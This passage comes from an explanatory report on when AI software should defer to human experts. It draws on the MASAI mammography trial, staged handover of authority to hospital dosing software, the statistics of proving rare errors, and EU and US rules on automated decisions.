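Every version of deferral depends on the AI assigning a higher chance of error to the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose the hospital's software can't distinguish the 1,000 hard doses from the easy ones and refers 1,000 at random. The expected loss is then 142,000, compared with 130,000 if it referred nothing. The hospital has paid for doctors to review mostly easy cases, on which they do worse than the software.

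Learned estimates of error are least reliable where training data are scarce. A new drug or a changed laboratory method may cause the software to make errors unlike any in its training data while its confidence stays high. In the experiments on AI safety judgements described earlier, confidence also poorly predicted who was right.

The doctor's performance is just as hard to predict. Mozannar and Sontag note that an expert may have information the model never sees, and the model must still learn where that information helps. Both papers assume the expert's performance stays fixed, but doctors who receive only the hard cases may get better at them through practice, or worse because they no longer see normal cases.

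A hospital can add rules that make the software refer certain cases to a doctor however confident it is, such as every child, every patient with a missing kidney test, and every dose more than double the previous one. Doctors could also set a random sample of the doses that the software would have set alone, without seeing its answers. If they sample 200 doses a month and the software errs in 1% of them, they should find about two errors. Finding eight would suggest that the error rate is nearer 4% and that the software should have referred many of these cases.

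### How breast screening divides the work

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries struggle to find enough radiologists to do this. A Swedish randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested a way to reduce the number of readings. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

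Radiologists still read every scan. The software decided how much human attention each scan received, but never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

The table combines three reports. The reading counts come from Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the number of cancers found in the full trial of about 106,000 women. The last three rows come from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between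 a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, while screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (rate ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the trial met its standard for being no worse,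 but it did not establish that the AI prevents interval cancers.

Finding more cancers can also do harm. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 60 cancers that had not spread beyond where they began, compared with 38 in the other group. Some of these would never have caused illness, and treating them does harm. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of dividing the work differently from the effect of marking the scans. Sixteen radiologists did all the readings at one centre, using one make of scanner.

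The trial did not test letting the software clear low-risk scans alone, but earlier studies of the same software, cited by Lång and colleagues, give some idea of how many cancers this would miss. In those studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so the other 10% to 13% would have been missed if nobody had read the lower-scoring scans. At five cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one cancer in every 1,500 lower-scoring scans. Under the deferral rule, a radiologist should keep reading these scans if finding one cancer is worth more than 1,500 readings. A screening service might decide that it is, or might stop reading only the scans with the lowest scores.

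### Handing over authority in stages

The deferral rule requires error rates that nobody knows when the software is new. A hospital can measure these rates by giving the software authority gradually, and separately for each type of decision. The software might order routine fluids on its own while still only advising on blood thinners.

| Stage | What the software does | Test before it starts | Reason to go back |
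|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records a dose that nobody treating the patient sees | It performs well on past cases | It makes errors that developers can't explain |
| Advice | Shows the doctor a dose | Specialists find its shadow doses safe in each main group of patients | Doctors do worse with the advice than without it |
| Approval of each action | Orders the dose once a doctor approves | Doctors catch enough planted errors at the normal workload | The catch rate falls below an agreed minimum |
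| Action with a chance to reverse | Orders the dose, which staff can cancel or counteract | In drills, staff notice wrong doses and reverse them before they do harm | A reversal comes too late |
| Action alone | Orders the dose with no individual check | Its expected loss is below that of referral, and serious errors are rarer than an agreed limit | A serious error, a change in the patients, or a new version of the software |

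In *shadow mode*, the hospital records the software's decisions and compares them with the doctors', but doesn't carry them out or show them to the doctors. With an advisory system, doctors can quietly correct a dose, which biases the records. In shadow mode they never see the software's dose, so they can't correct it or be anchored by it when making their own decisions.

Running an AI on live cases without letting it affect decisions, known as shadow mode, can reveal problems that past data hide. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography software. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, with slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it in shadow mode on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. These cases differed enough from the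 old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a scan. Had the software been making decisions, the uncorrected threshold would have affected women's care.

However, shadow mode doesn't show what would have happened to a patient on the software's dose, or how doctors will respond once they see the dose. The advice stage therefore needs its own test of how doctors respond, with some working without advice for comparison.

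Later stages aren't always more dangerous than earlier ones. A fourth stage with a slow infusion, an antidote and a nurse who watches for bleeding could be safer than a third stage in which doctors approve everything. Some stages may also be unworkable. A driver, for example, can't approve each turn of the wheel.

A hospital can withdraw the software's authority only if its staff can still do the work. At three minutes each, 10,000 doses a month take 500 hours of doctors' time. A hospital that has cut those hours from its rota, or whose younger doctors have never calculated a dose, will be reluctant to withdraw that authority even when its own rules require it. Hospitals should therefore keep enough trained staff to take over from the software, and practise doing so before they need to.

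The hospital should also set its conditions for returning to human approval before the software begins to act alone, since they will be harder to agree on after an accident. Those conditions will sometimes cause a false alarm. If the software averages one serious error in 100,000 decisions, a month of 10,000 decisions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Returning to approval for a few weeks while specialists investigate is a small burden. Two serious errors in a month would happen by chance only about once in 200 months, so the hospital should then assume that something is wrong.

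### How many decisions prove that serious errors are rare

Suppose the hospital will let the software act alone only if it makes fewer than one serious error in 100,000 decisions. Even a long run without errors may be luck. If the true rate is *s*, the chance of no serious error in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *s*, the hospital needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

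*n* ≈ 3/*s*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a limit of one in 100,000, the hospital needs about 300,000 decisions without a serious error. At 10,000 doses a month, that takes two and a half years. If one serious error occurs, it needs about 474,000 decisions in total.

Even these figures hold only if someone notices every serious error. If specialists recognise only half, the hospital needs 600,000 decisions. Checking 300,000 doses at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, so most hospitals would examine only those where the software and the doctor disagreed. That takes much less time, but it misses errors that both made.

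The decisions must also be independent. If the software adjusts each patient's infusion every hour for 100 hours, 300,000 decisions may cover only 3,000 patients. A flaw that affects one patient in 5,000 could easily not appear in that group, then cause many dangerous doses in a row when an affected patient arrives.

This kind of proof can become impractical, as it does for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. An article on the report, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives its benchmark for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving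 day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the same fleet would need more than 200 years to drive the roughly 5 billion miles that would give an even chance of proving an improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety, as measured by deaths and injuries, before cars go on sale. Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles, reported in 2025, are about a fifth of the smaller figure. They provide much better evidence about common crashes than about deaths.

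Counting more common events shortens the test. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags protect people in driverless cars too. He read RAND's graph as showing that a million miles would be enough, or 10,000 miles for each of 100 cars. Thomas (2016), in a reply with the same title, added that the cars must face the same range of conditions as human drivers, with the same frequency. A hospital could similarly count all wrong doses. But software might make fewer small mistakes than doctors and more fatal ones, so counting common errors gives only indirect evidence about rare ones.

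Direct evidence is also specific to the software version that produced it. MASAI used a single version throughout. Developers who retrain a dosing model might fix a hundred known errors and introduce three that nobody has seen, and 300,000 safe decisions by the old model don't rule this out. The hospital has to start counting safe decisions from zero again unless it can show that the new version behaves the same way.

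A company can sometimes keep part of the old evidence by running the new version on the recorded cases. If the two versions choose the same dose in 297,000 of 300,000 cases, specialists need to examine only the 3,000 that differ. This is weaker evidence than a fresh trial, because developers may have trained the new version on those same cases, and because the old version's earlier doses affected each patient's later condition. A company that updates its model every month may never collect this many cases on a single version, so it has to rely more on limits that a model update doesn't change, such as the pump's maximum dose.

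### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. If any human involvement were enough, an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision.

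In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it (the law firm Michalsons' wording) when deciding whether to enter a contract. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that a person will pay their debts and sells these scores to banks. Because the banks decide whether to lend, SCHUFA could say that it only advised.

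The court relied on how banks used the score. It drew on the German court's account that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in people's protection. People affected by automated decisions have a right to information about the logic involved, but a bank may not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

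The court didn't specify how often a person must depart from a score before the decision counts as human. The signs of careless review described earlier would be better evidence of who is deciding than the rate of agreement alone. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The article has exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary to a contract and for those that national or EU law authorises. Under the first two, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result. That safeguard works only if the reviewer forms an independent judgement despite having seen the automated result.

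Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding an output and stopping the system. For some systems that identify people from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

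Article 14 covers the risk that reviewers will trust the AI too much, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A developer could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and doctors might still miss most of the software's errors. The physicians trained in AI literacy still showed automation bias, so knowing about it doesn't reliably prevent it.

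American law draws a different line, between software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device and software that it doesn't. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) interprets an exemption that Congress created in 2016. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the conditions for the exemption. Among other things, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional and be meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

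If a product fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Dosing software that shows a doctor the kidney test result, the formula and the evidence behind its dose might qualify for the exemption. Software that sets the pump itself would not, because it does more than recommend.

The 2026 guidance relaxed the test. The FDA will no longer enforce device rules against some software that offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The guidance also removed most of the earlier wording that automatically failed software for urgent decisions. But the FDA will now consider both the urgency of the decision and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis independently, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.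 This fits the evidence from aircraft and cars, where people with only seconds to respond often couldn't use the information they had.

The American test still concerns what the manufacturer intends and what the clinician can review. A doctor who can read the reasons for a dose may approve it without reading them, or may find the reasons for a wrong dose convincing. A court following the SCHUFA reasoning would look at what doctors did with the recommended doses, whereas the FDA's exemption could keep software outside device regulation even on a ward where doctors approve nearly every dose within nine seconds.
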